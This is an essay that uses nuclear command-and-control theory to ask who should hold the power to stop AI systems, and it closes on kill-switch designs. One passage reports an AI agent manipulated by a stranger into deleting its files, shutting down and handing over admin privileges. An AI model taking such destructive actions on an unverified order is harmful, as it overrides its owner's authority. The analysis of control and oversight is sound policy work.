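# Assertive and delegative control: who should hold the power to stop AI systems

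## What are assertive and delegative control?

Assertive control and delegative control are two ways of deciding who can use nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep that power for themselves through rules, custody of the weapons or locks that only they can open. Under delegative control, the commanders who hold the weapons have the means and the discretion to use them. Political scientists developed the distinction around the end of the Cold War, mainly from the American experience, and have since applied it to the smaller nuclear powers. Both terms describe pure cases, but in practice states mix the two and have moved back and forth between them as the military threat and domestic politics changed.

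The same choice arises with other drastic powers that one person may need urgently and another may abuse. The power to stop an AI system is one of these, and the same terms apply to it with some changes.

### The always/never dilemma

The people who run a nuclear arsenal must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off for any other reason. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the conflict between these two demands in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* and called it the always/never dilemma, a name the field still uses.

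Both demands are about preventing war. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that an enemy has a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis, if it believes a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable. But a single detonation that nobody had properly ordered could also set off escalation.

The simplest illustration is probably the choice of whether to keep weapons assembled. A state that fears a surprise attack can keep each warhead fitted to its missile, ready to fire. The political scientist Arceneaux points out in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that this readiness also removes barriers to a launch that the state's leaders don't want. The state could instead store its warheads and missiles apart, so that no local commander could fire one without help from elsewhere. This makes misuse harder,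 but it also makes retaliation harder, because assembly takes time and the enemy may destroy the parts first.

An unwanted launch can be accidental, caused by mishandling or bad design, or unauthorised, when a custodian fires without permission. Arceneaux's definition of an unauthorised launch covers a loyal commander who fires the weapon to keep the enemy from capturing it when his position is about to fall, as well as a madman.

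Some safety measures barely reduce readiness. American warheads carry sensors that keep them inert until they have gone through the spin and changes of altitude of a real delivery, and the crew doesn't have to do anything. Engineers can also quantify this kind of safety. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the limit as a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in any credible accident. The risk that an officer will act alone is hard to calculate this way. The dilemma is also hardest with this risk, because whatever stops a disobedient officer is likely to slow down an obedient one too.

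The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires the people who build and maintain American warheads to guard against both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use", which sabotage of a component might cause. They must also check whether a control that serves one purpose harms another, and document the trade-off. Feaver told the senators that the best balance shifts with technology and with the enemies a country faces, so somebody has to keep adjusting it.

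### Rules, custody and locks

Arceneaux sorts the means of control into administrative measures (who may decide), physical measures (who holds the weapon) and technical measures (what locks the weapon has).

In a fully assertive system, only the top leadership can start a launch, while in a delegative one an officer far down the chain of command can do so without asking permission. Assertive states often store warheads apart from their missiles and spread them among several sites, whereas delegative states leave complete weapons with the armed forces at all times. An assertive arsenal also has many locks, and the centre keeps the codes. A delegative arsenal has few or no locks, or its local commanders already have what they need to open them.

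The standard example of a lock is the permissive action link (PAL), a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it until someone enters the right code. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) pieced together its history from open sources in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. President Kennedy ordered the installation of PALs in June 1962. The original worry was that the United States did not really control the nuclear weapons it had placed in several allied European countries. The first PALs were electromechanical, and some weapons simply had combination locks. More recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and too many wrong entries permanently disable the weapon.

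Researchers disagree somewhat about how much protection this gives. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), the political scientist Narang (2019) writes that PALs can only delay use, not prevent it. Bellovin agrees about the early ones but found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type. For many purposes delay would be enough, since it gives the rightful owner time to get the weapon back.

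PALs are important for the theory because they separate holding a weapon from being able to use it. Without such a lock, a leader who wanted to be sure that soldiers could not fire had to keep the weapons, or some vital part of them, out of their hands. A PAL lets the leader station the weapon near the front and keep the code in the capital.

That works only as long as the rules and the people around the lock work too. Feaver writes that software (procedures, such as who gets the codes) beats hardware, and that "wetware" (the people who carry out the procedures) beats both. In an extreme case, Bellovin reports that by 1974 strategic missiles based in the United States had coded controls, with the launch code set to 00000000. If so, the crews were about as free to launch as they would have been with no lock. Feaver also describes a "paradox of control", in which the harder the centre tries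 to restrict its subordinates, the more reason they have to find ways round the restrictions, and the centre may never learn of them. An arsenal under formally assertive control can therefore be a good deal more delegative in practice.

### Failing safe and failing deadly

Assertive control is vulnerable to what strategists call decapitation, in which an enemy kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces. This may leave many working weapons that nobody can fire. Delegative control survives such an attack, but it is vulnerable to a custodian who acts alone. According to Arceneaux, a state that relies on it has almost nothing but the professionalism of its officers to prevent accidental or unauthorised use.

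Positive control ensures that an ordered action happens. Negative control prevents the action when no order has come. A radio link that can survive an attack adds to positive control, and a PAL adds to negative control. The US military even measures the positive side as a probability, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a study of testing rules at US Strategic Command: the chance that crews will receive a valid message and then do everything necessary to commit the weapon. (Usage is not consistent, unfortunately. The Department of Defense also writes of "positive control" when it means secure custody, which is closer to negative control as defined here.)

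Narang pairs positive control with delegation rather than with strong central control, because the surest way to guarantee a launch after a devastating attack is to let the people holding the weapons carry it out themselves. A force built this way will "fail deadly", meaning its crews can still fire if orders stop coming. Narang's example is the British submarine force, whose boats carry everything needed for a launch. A state that puts negative control first, which Narang classes as assertive, builds a force that will "fail safe", so nothing launches if orders stop.

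Engineers used the term "fail safe" before nuclear planners did. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces one of its first nuclear uses to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Under its scheme, bombers on alert could take off immediately but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction. If the instruction never arrived, for any reason, there would be no attack. This was a clever way to ease the dilemma, because the aircraft would be out of reach of a surprise strike on their bases while the decision stayed with the centre.

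When weapons fail to launch, the force has failed safe if nobody entitled to order a launch had ordered one. If the president had given the order and the weapons did not respond, the force has failed "impotent", in Feaver's phrase.

### Authority and ability

Much of the confusion about who "controls" a nuclear weapon goes away once one separates the legal or political right to use it from the physical means. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) call these authority and ability in *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of launch procedures in the nuclear-armed states. In most nuclear states, perhaps all, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability.

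Authority and ability can exist separately. A president has the authority to order a strike but cannot personally launch anything, and relies on a chain of people to recognise the order and act on it. Even proving the president's identity takes some equipment. Bellovin mentions that President Carter's authorisation codes once went to the cleaners. Carter still had the authority to order a strike, but he might have had difficulty exercising it. American bomber crews on airborne alert in the early Cold War could physically have delivered their bombs, but had no right to do so without orders.

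The two-person rule limits only people's ability to act. In the American version, at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Elsewhere in the chain, two people may have to turn keys together or enter two halves of a code. These requirements make it more likely that a weapon will fire only on a proper order. They don't limit the person who gives the order, who in the United States is the president alone.

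Full delegative control gives the same people both the authority and the ability to fire. Arceneaux and Narang both classify states by ability, because they consider what people can do a better guide to the danger than what they are authorised to do. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, therefore counts an arrangement as delegative if the custodians have the ability to fire at any time, "even if not the authority". Every state hands over that ability at some point, because someone in the military must deliver the weapon. Some states keep it with the central leadership in peacetime and release it early in a crisis, which Arceneaux calls conditional control.

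Authority can also move through pre-delegation, which is advance permission to act without a fresh order when stated conditions hold. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from once top-secret instructions, based on an authorisation that President Eisenhower gave in 1957. These allowed American forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for the president or a stand-in to decide. The instructions replace the order the president would have given, so a commander who follows them acts legally.

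Pre-delegation exists for the moment when nobody can reach Washington, so a commander with permission to launch must already have the PAL code and everything else that a legitimate launch order requires. Feaver and Geers note that the same commander could therefore make an illegitimate order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

### Civilian control as a third aim

Feaver and Geers add a third demand to the original two, turning the dilemma into a trilemma. American leaders also wanted civilian control of nuclear weapons, and far more of it than they expected for ordinary arms.

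A weapon that fires only on a proper order satisfies "never", but who controls it depends on whose orders count as proper. Feaver and Geers discuss a scheme called devolution, in which command passes from a president who is dead or out of reach to the secretary of defence, then to the highest-ranking officer left, and so on down. Devolution would serve "always" well, because there would be someone to give the order, and it need not violate "never" if the rules recognised that officer's order as valid. But it could leave a general to decide on nuclear war without any elected person having a say, and Feaver and Geers doubt that American civilians would ever agree to it.

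Pre-delegation is harder to judge on civilian control, which the two authors list among both its benefits and its drawbacks. The president writes the conditions, can make them as narrow as he or she likes, and can take the power back once communications return. But actual control could pass to the military very quickly, even while legal control stayed with the president. Both points seem right to me, and which would matter more in a war depends on whether the commanders followed their instructions.

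Civilian control also leaves a gap of its own. A rash order from a president is still an authorised order, and it would pass every test of authenticity on its way down. Lewis and Tertrais think that in the middle of a crisis even a completely irrational one might go through. Assertive control protects against the people at the edge, and offers much less against the person at the centre. (Whether civilians really are the more cautious party is a question of evidence, which the definitions cannot settle.)

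### The power to stop

With AI systems, the dispute is over the power to stop them. Stop authority is the recognised right to order that a running AI system be halted, restricted or withdrawn. Stop ability is the practical means of doing this, and someone without stop authority may have it. A missed stop occurs when nobody stops a dangerous system in time. A false stop occurs when somebody stops a system by mistake, without authority or for an improper purpose. Because stops for an improper purpose count, even the rightful holder of the power can commit a false stop, which makes the term wider than the nuclear "never". Three kinds of actor have a claim to stop authority: the developer, meaning the company that trains an AI model and usually controls access to it; the government; and the operator, meaning the business, agency or armed force that runs the system for its own purposes. Each may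 have a lean, a tendency to risk missed stops in order to avoid false ones, or the reverse. Who should hold stop authority over AI systems, and could lawmakers divide it so that these actors' leans check one another?

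## Do civilians and soldiers lean in opposite directions over nuclear weapons?

There is fairly good evidence for the usual view that soldiers want nuclear weapons ready in the field, but much weaker evidence that civilians want them under tight central control. A series of American presidents gave military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and kept that permission in force for most of twenty years.

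### Why officers would want the weapons in their own hands

The theoretical case comes from organisation theory, the study of how large organisations behave and why they often don't do what their leaders intend. The political scientists Barry Posen of MIT and Scott Sagan of Stanford applied it to armed forces. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen used it to examine how France, Britain and Germany prepared for war between the world wars.

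Arceneaux draws on both of them to explain why armed forces would prefer delegative control. Officers want resources, freedom to run their own internal affairs, and command of operations. They also rely heavily on routines, since a large force cannot coordinate if every unit improvises. Delegation serves most of these interests. If a unit holds its weapons and knows in advance when it may fire them, its officers can write procedures, train for them, and carry them out without waiting for a political leader who may be slow, confused or dead. Under assertive control, the most important step in the plan depends on somebody outside the organisation.

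MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes, traces much of this to uncertainty. Armed forces spend most of their time at peace, with no reliable test of whether their plans would work, and then they may lose a war in days. Officers try to remove whatever uncertainty they can, including the uncertainty civilian intervention creates. When civilians oversee operations closely, officers fight to regain their autonomy. They also use the secrecy they need against an enemy as a convenient reason to keep their own politicians out. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. According to the notes, officers also have an unusually strong interest in their organisation's size and independence because, unlike doctors or lawyers,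 they have only one possible employer.

Sagan's own argument is mostly about preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Sagan (2001) argues in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that officers are more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable in the long run, partly because of who joins the forces and partly because of how they are trained. If they expect war anyway, it makes sense to them to fight while the enemy is weak. Attacking first also lets officers carry out their own plan while the enemy improvises. And because their job is to win, they tend to give less thought to allies, domestic politics or the occupation of a defeated country.

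In the early Cold War, some senior American officers favored attacking the Soviet Union, and civilian leaders refused. The Truman administration considered and rejected preventive war in April 1950. That September Major General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air University, told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and lost his job for it. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, was still recommending an attack in 1954. President Eisenhower refused, largely because he expected even a successful nuclear strike to lead to a long and costly conventional war. He also thought victory would leave the United States with a dictatorial government and vast enemy territories it was in no condition to occupy.

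Sagan finds the same lean in India, where civilians control the armed forces unusually tightly. In late 1986 the Indian army began a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops and live ammunition. A senior associate of General Krishnaswami Sundarji, the army chief, said Sundarji designed it to provoke Pakistan into a response that would justify an attack on its nuclear programme. Another general wrote in his memoirs that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know of these plans. But the civilians did not all lean the same way either. At a meeting in January 1987, Gandhi considered striking first because he feared that Pakistan might start a war, and a defence ministry adviser helped to talk the group out of it.

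The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely, doubted that officers are keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan accepts in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with Waltz, that Waltz may be right about military interventions in general. He defends only the narrower claim that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war.

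Wanting to attack is also different from wanting the power to decide on an attack. When Anderson told the reporter, "Give me the order to do it," he conceded that someone else had to give the order. Generals who lobby the president for a war may be dangerous, but they are working within assertive control.

General Curtis LeMay is better evidence for a lean towards delegation. As head of SAC in 1950, he argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed that he had gained this authority in practice. By 1957, Feaver and Geers report, he was telling a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground". His case also illustrates why civilians worry about delegation. He had first wanted a way to retaliate if no government was left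 to give the order, but he was now talking about starting the nuclear exchange himself, on his own reading of Soviet intentions, with the president alive and in reach.

### Custody and locks in the United States

The first American dispute was over who should keep the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. In 1948 the armed forces asked for custody, arguing that they might need the weapons at short notice and had to be familiar with them. President Truman refused. Civilians were on both sides of the dispute, since James Forrestal, who put the military's case to Truman, was the civilian secretary of defence. Forrestal was responsible for military readiness, which was only one of Truman's concerns.

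Presidents transferred nuclear weapons to the armed forces in stages. Truman released nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War. Eisenhower moved most of the stockpile into military hands over the following decade, and Johnson transferred the rest in 1967. Changes in weapon design also encouraged the shift. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which the commission could hold back, but by the late 1950s engineers were sealing the core inside the weapon. After that, civilians could prevent soldiers from using a weapon only by keeping the whole weapon or putting a lock on it.

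President Kennedy chose to lock the weapons, at least those in Europe. Officers objected that the lock, called a permissive action link, was one more part that could fail, and that the code might not arrive during a battle. They also disliked what the device implied about their loyalty. Arceneaux notes that members of the Royal Navy responded similarly when outsiders called for more civilian oversight of British nuclear weapons, saying that officers of "the Senior Service" should be trusted with them. British civilians agreed. The Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that locks of this kind are "not relevant" on submarines because so many people must act together to launch a missile.

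The US Navy also kept such locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War. Narang notes that their crews could have launched even after losing contact with Washington. The Pentagon did not decide to add coded controls until 1994.

It's hard to tell from the American record alone how much of this was the Navy getting its way, because the submarine's mission also favored leaving the locks off. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, so a lock that depends on a message from the capital is riskier there than on an army base. The early locks were meant to protect against capture by an enemy or a mutinous ally, and a submarine at sea is much harder to capture than a bunker in West Germany. A civilian with no loyalty to the Navy might have left the locks off too.

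### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower authorised pre-delegation in 1957, which counts against the view that civilians always lean towards central control. The public had no confirmation that presidents had given such permission until the National Security Archive published declassified papers in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

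Eisenhower began with air defence. In the mid-1950s he approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation is strongest for air defence. Defensive missiles are useful for only a few minutes, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so launching one by mistake would be less likely to set off a wider war than dropping a bomb on Soviet soil.

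Eisenhower went further than the 1957 guidelines when, after more than two years of drafting, he approved detailed instructions for retaliation as well as defence. They covered only major attacks, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a large assault on the main American forces abroad. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a lawful stand-in. A draft from February 1957, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb), limited commanders to the number and size of weapons that the situation required, and required them to report any use at once. The instructions for the Atlantic commander, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* (Office of the Historian), included a procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened, and required him to warn his bomber crews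 that he might recall them in flight.

These limits were real, but they left commanders a lot of discretion. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact armies had suddenly overwhelmed those forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the president had been out of reach, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had doubts about this, but he accepted the risk because he trusted his senior commanders and was confident that the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

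That trust did not extend far down the chain of command. Reviewing a draft at a June 1958 meeting, Eisenhower objected that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He tightened the wording several times so that nobody could assume the authority through accident or bad information. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else.

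Eisenhower may have brought a soldier's lean into civilian office, having spent most of his working life in the army and commanded the Allied invasion of Europe, but his successors also let commanders hold authority to launch. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders, all three- or four-star officers, had that authority from Eisenhower's administration to Gerald Ford's in the 1970s. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the same year Kennedy ordered the locks, General Lauris Norstad, the supreme allied commander in Europe, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviets attacked Western Europe.

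Under Johnson, a plan code-named Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or could not be found. A Soviet attack that killed the president could therefore have led to a nuclear strike on China as well. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of the two countries and keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these permissions, but whether any survive is secret.

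Burr repeats the political scientist Peter Roman's question of why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control" over such dangerous weapons, and treats it as still open. Part of the answer is probably cost. Feaver and Geers observe that a communications network able to survive every possible attack would have been ruinously expensive, if anyone could have built it at all, whereas pre-delegation cost almost nothing. The legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate to the cabinet, was no substitute for pre-delegation. Few of these people would have been ready to run a nuclear war, even if they had survived the start of it.

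Kennedy's two policies of 1962 are also more consistent than they first seem. The locks took the ability to fire away from a large number of units, many of them on allied soil. Pre-delegation gave authority to a few very senior officers, whom the president had appointed and could dismiss. The decision to delegate also remained with the president. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 policy paper in *The President and the Bomb*, reserved any advance authorisation to him. On this reading, presidents were fairly comfortable delegating to the top of the armed forces and uncomfortable delegating lower down, which is a lean of a kind, though not one against soldiers as such.

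Feaver and Geers still expect the two groups to behave differently once a war has begun. Officers may want to use nuclear weapons to save their forces or hold territory, and may fear losing the weapons if they wait. Civilians may prefer to accept battlefield losses to keep the war from escalating. A president could sign a pre-delegation order and still be much slower to fire than the general who received it.

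### When states delegate

Every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, so Narang argues that we should ask when a state delegates rather than whether it does. The usual labels obscure the timing because they mostly describe arsenals in peacetime.

He thinks China would delegate late. Its land-based missile units have traditionally kept warheads and missiles apart, and its leaders would hand over the ability to fire only with the order to launch, possibly after a nuclear attack on China. This was his judgement in 2019, and he thought China's new missile submarines might change it. Israel and apartheid South Africa planned to act in the middle of a war, mainly to alarm the United States into helping them. South Africa kept its six bombs in pieces. If it was losing, it planned to tell Western governments about them and then perhaps test one. Pakistan and probably North Korea would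 delegate early in a crisis. The United States, Britain and probably France delegated in peacetime.

Some states that delegate in peacetime are confident that their crews will not misuse the weapons. Others might accept the risk of misuse because they are so afraid of losing contact with their crews in the first hours of a war. Narang thinks that probably no state is in the second position now, although Pakistan may have been for a while after its first tests in 1998, when it had no dedicated command system and was soon fighting India.

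The American case counts against any simple link between civilian rule and central control. Narang writes that no other nuclear power seems to delegate the ability to fire as much as the United States did and does, yet American civilians have never lost control of their armed forces. Sagan, however, describes the system the Americans eventually built as assertive, with tight civilian control at the top. Both descriptions are defensible, because Sagan is referring to who makes the decisions and Narang to who could physically carry out a launch.

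The timing also affects what kind of mistake is likely. Early in a war with India, Pakistan might send its Nasr missiles, short-range weapons for use against advancing troops, towards the front. If the missile crews then lost touch with their leaders, each brigadier with a battery would have to judge for himself whether the Indian advance threatened the existence of the state. Narang says that Pakistan may have ten red lines instead of one. None of these officers would have been free to fire a week earlier, so a study of the peacetime arrangements would not reveal this danger.

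### India, Pakistan and Britain

Arceneaux defines types of nuclear control by when delegation happens. He keeps the term "assertive" for late delegation and "delegative" for delegation in peacetime, and calls the category between them "conditional".

| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders become able to fire | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
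| Weapons in peacetime | In parts, at separate sites | In parts, close together | Assembled, with the forces |
| Locks | Extensive | Commanders can bypass them | Few or none |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |
| Example | India | Pakistan | Britain |

Conditional control is probably a sensible compromise in peacetime, but the switch to delegative control can make a crisis more dangerous. A state may fit warheads to its missiles only to protect itself, but its enemy will see preparations for an attack and may strike before they are complete. The state's leaders also lose some control over the weapons just when everyone is short of time and reliable information.

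Earlier theories of why a state chooses one type over another named several causes, including outside threats and relations between civilians and soldiers, but did not settle which would prevail if they conflicted. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, credits Narang with posing that question and answers it by putting three variables in order.

The most important factor is whether the state has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces. If it does, it needs that enemy to believe an invasion could quickly turn nuclear, so its leaders cannot hold on to the weapons until late in a crisis. They will delegate in peacetime if they feel secure at home. If they also fear a coup or a rebellion, they will keep the weapons under central control in peacetime and delegate early in a crisis. Leaders who face threats at home but no such enemy abroad will choose assertive control, because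 they mainly worry that rivals might seize the weapons.

The preferences of the armed forces matter only when the state is safe on both fronts. Then they get the delegative control they want if they have military autonomy, meaning that they largely run their own affairs. To avoid a circular argument, Arceneaux measures autonomy outside the nuclear field, for example by who picks senior commanders and who decides on deployments and doctrine.

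India and Britain are the most useful pair for testing whether civilians and soldiers lean in opposite directions. Arceneaux judges that both countries were reasonably secure at home and abroad, and that neither planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Civilians were firmly in charge in both, yet the two countries ended up with opposite systems for controlling their nuclear weapons.

Indian civilians kept the armed forces almost entirely out of the nuclear weapons programme. After independence they abolished the post of commander-in-chief so that no single officer could challenge them. Even the air force, which would have had to deliver the bomb, had only a marginal part in the programme until the early 1990s. At least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a defence research agency held the detonators and other parts, and the armed forces had the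 aircraft and missiles. The prime minister had to approve each of four steps towards readiness. Arun Prakash, a retired Indian admiral, told Arceneaux that a key reason for excluding the military was fear of the power that nuclear weapons would give it in domestic politics. If he is right, Indian civilians were more concerned about their own position than about an unauthorised launch.

British civilians left control of nuclear weapons largely to military officers. In 1948 the chiefs of staff set up a committee, made up entirely of senior officers, to oversee how the country would manage and use its future nuclear weapons. By 1954 the chiefs had told Bomber Command that it could mobilise before civilian approval arrived. A review in the early 1960s confirmed that only the prime minister could authorise nuclear use, but it left the forces able to act without him if the government had been destroyed.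 Fear of a Soviet first strike does not explain this delegation very well, because it began before British leaders worried much about such a strike and has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed.

The officers in both countries probably wanted much the same thing, and the difference was in whether civilians let them have it.

Pakistan is a harder test for the theory of military preferences, because the army runs the arsenal there. Soldiers have taken over the government four times, and the generals have kept control of nuclear policy even under civilian prime ministers. They keep the warheads partly disassembled, with the pieces perhaps no more than ten kilometres apart. The locks need a twelve-digit code, though technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them in an emergency. Officers who simply preferred delegation would presumably leave finished weapons with the field commanders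 all the time. But a general at headquarters may have to worry about a civilian rival, an extremist group or a disloyal subordinate getting near the weapons, so he has the same reasons as a prime minister to keep the pieces apart.

Arceneaux interprets Pakistan's system as a response to two competing pressures. India's stronger army pushes the generals towards delegation, while instability at home pushes them towards central control.

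Arceneaux's theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases, or eight of nine without North Korea, where the evidence is thin. That is a good score, but with so few cases a couple of judgement calls matter a lot. For example, Arceneaux counts India as safe from a superior neighbour because mountains make an invasion difficult, even though China beat India in a war in 1962. Had he decided otherwise, his theory would have wrongly predicted delegative control for India. Narang suspects that India may be moving towards earlier delegation, while the Indian officials Arceneaux interviewed expected civilians to keep control.

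### How much depends on being a civilian or a soldier

Officers who hold nuclear weapons seem to lean towards delegation, but probably as much because their job is to keep the weapons ready as because they are soldiers. Pakistan's generals also have to keep the weapons away from rivals, and in peacetime they behave rather like India's civilians.

Civilians have been less consistent than soldiers about delegation. Indian leaders distrusted their armed forces and shut them out, British leaders trusted theirs, and American presidents delegated when they feared that a surprise attack would cut them off. American civilians were more consistent in refusing to start a nuclear war. Eisenhower turned down a preventive attack in 1954 and signed the pre-delegation order three years later. The two decisions were compatible because he wanted to avoid a war and to keep the Soviets from thinking they could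 win one by killing him.

Military autonomy affects how much the officers' preference counts, but according to Arceneaux it determines how a state controls its arsenal only where leaders feel safe both at home and abroad. Whom the leaders fear is probably a better predictor of how the state will control its arsenal than whether they are soldiers or civilians.

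## What changes when the power in question is to stop an AI system?

The always/never dilemma applies to stopping too. "Always" now means that a justified order to stop an AI system halts it in time. "Never" means that nobody can halt it without authority. A missed stop violates the first demand and an unauthorised stop violates the second. (No lock prevents a false stop that the rightful holder orders.)

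The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds the same two failures even with escalator stop buttons. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had been more worried about the opposite mistake, and used to avoid publicising its escalator buttons because a prankster who pressed one could make riders fall. It decided to put up prominent signs in 1989, after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator was strangled.

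The Boston case also shows where the nuclear analogy is imperfect. Nuclear planners mostly worry that an order will not get through, but in Boston the button worked and nobody gave the order. This may be the usual problem with AI too. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the database is unlikely to include cases where a stop came early enough to prevent any harm.

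"Never" is also harder to apply, because it assumes that everyone knows who has authority. For American nuclear weapons, the president does. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) observe in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The two types of control carry over more easily. Under assertive control, only a central authority can stop the system. Under delegative control, people close to the system can stop it at their own discretion, as any rider can stop an escalator. Intermediate arrangements are common in industry. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

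### A stop button for missiles

Nuclear planners have also faced the question of stopping a weapon after launch. During test flights, a range safety officer can blow up a missile that goes off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that missiles carrying nuclear warheads had no such device. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or disable any of their own weapons launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel, a physicist, looked for an official American study of how to do this and found none.

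Strategic Air Command (SAC) had refused to put the device on operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which draws on the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, reports that SAC feared the Soviets would learn to set off the charges in flight. General Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay as SAC's commander, objected that anyone who knew about such a mechanism could use it to "dud" the weapons. According to Feaver and Geers, Power also told Congress that he had authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. So he accepted a delegated power to launch but opposed a power to call the launch off, which makes sense for someone whose job was to make sure the missiles arrived.

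Power's fear of a false stop was reasonable, though Frankel thought engineers could remove most of the risk. A random 32-bit destruct code, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepts at most 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. Spies are a bigger problem than guessing. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several sites and giving the system different roles in wartime and peacetime, but he admitted that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage.

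Civilian leaders never made SAC install the device, so this is better evidence of the fears of people responsible for readiness than of a disagreement between soldiers and civilians.

One of Frankel's rules transfers badly to AI. He wanted whoever had the authority to launch a missile to hold the power to destroy it, because only they could say which launches were unauthorised. That works for missiles because a president has no reason to protect one they never ordered launched. But somebody will often have started a dangerous AI system on purpose and still want it to run. If only that person can stop the system, stopping it depends on their willingness to admit a mistake.

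### Control of the system and control of the stop

A stop is itself a form of negative control, since it prevents the AI system from acting. Control over the AI system is therefore easy to confuse with control over the stop. A government that demands a kill switch is asserting control over the AI system. If it requires two officials to enter codes before the switch works, it is also asserting control over the stop. Someone can want tight control over the AI system but very little over the stop, or the reverse.

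The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the US government must have the contractual and technical authority to stop any AI system on which a military mission depends. It also argues that the government should be able to keep essential operations going if its relationship with the vendor breaks down, which would protect it if someone else stopped the system.

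A stop without a lock is easy to abuse. Perez describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that something outside the agent must check who is giving the order and whether they have the right to give it. But these checks take time. Officers used to complain that the code for a permissive action link might not arrive during a battle, and the same could happen with a lock on a stop.

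Another design reverses the default. In Hall's 2026 *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a version in which each chip in a data centre would need a message from "the authorities" every minute and would stop working if the message didn't come. The bombers of 1958 similarly turned back unless they received an order to continue. The authorities would have very tight control over the AI system, since the operator could not simply ignore an order to stop. But they would have much less control over who could stop it, because anyone who could block the message could shut down the data centre.

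Because of this ambiguity, "assertive" and "delegative" are most useful for AI when they describe who controls the power to stop a system. In this sense, a kill switch held by the government is assertive only if the government alone can use it.

### Why the lean probably depends on the job

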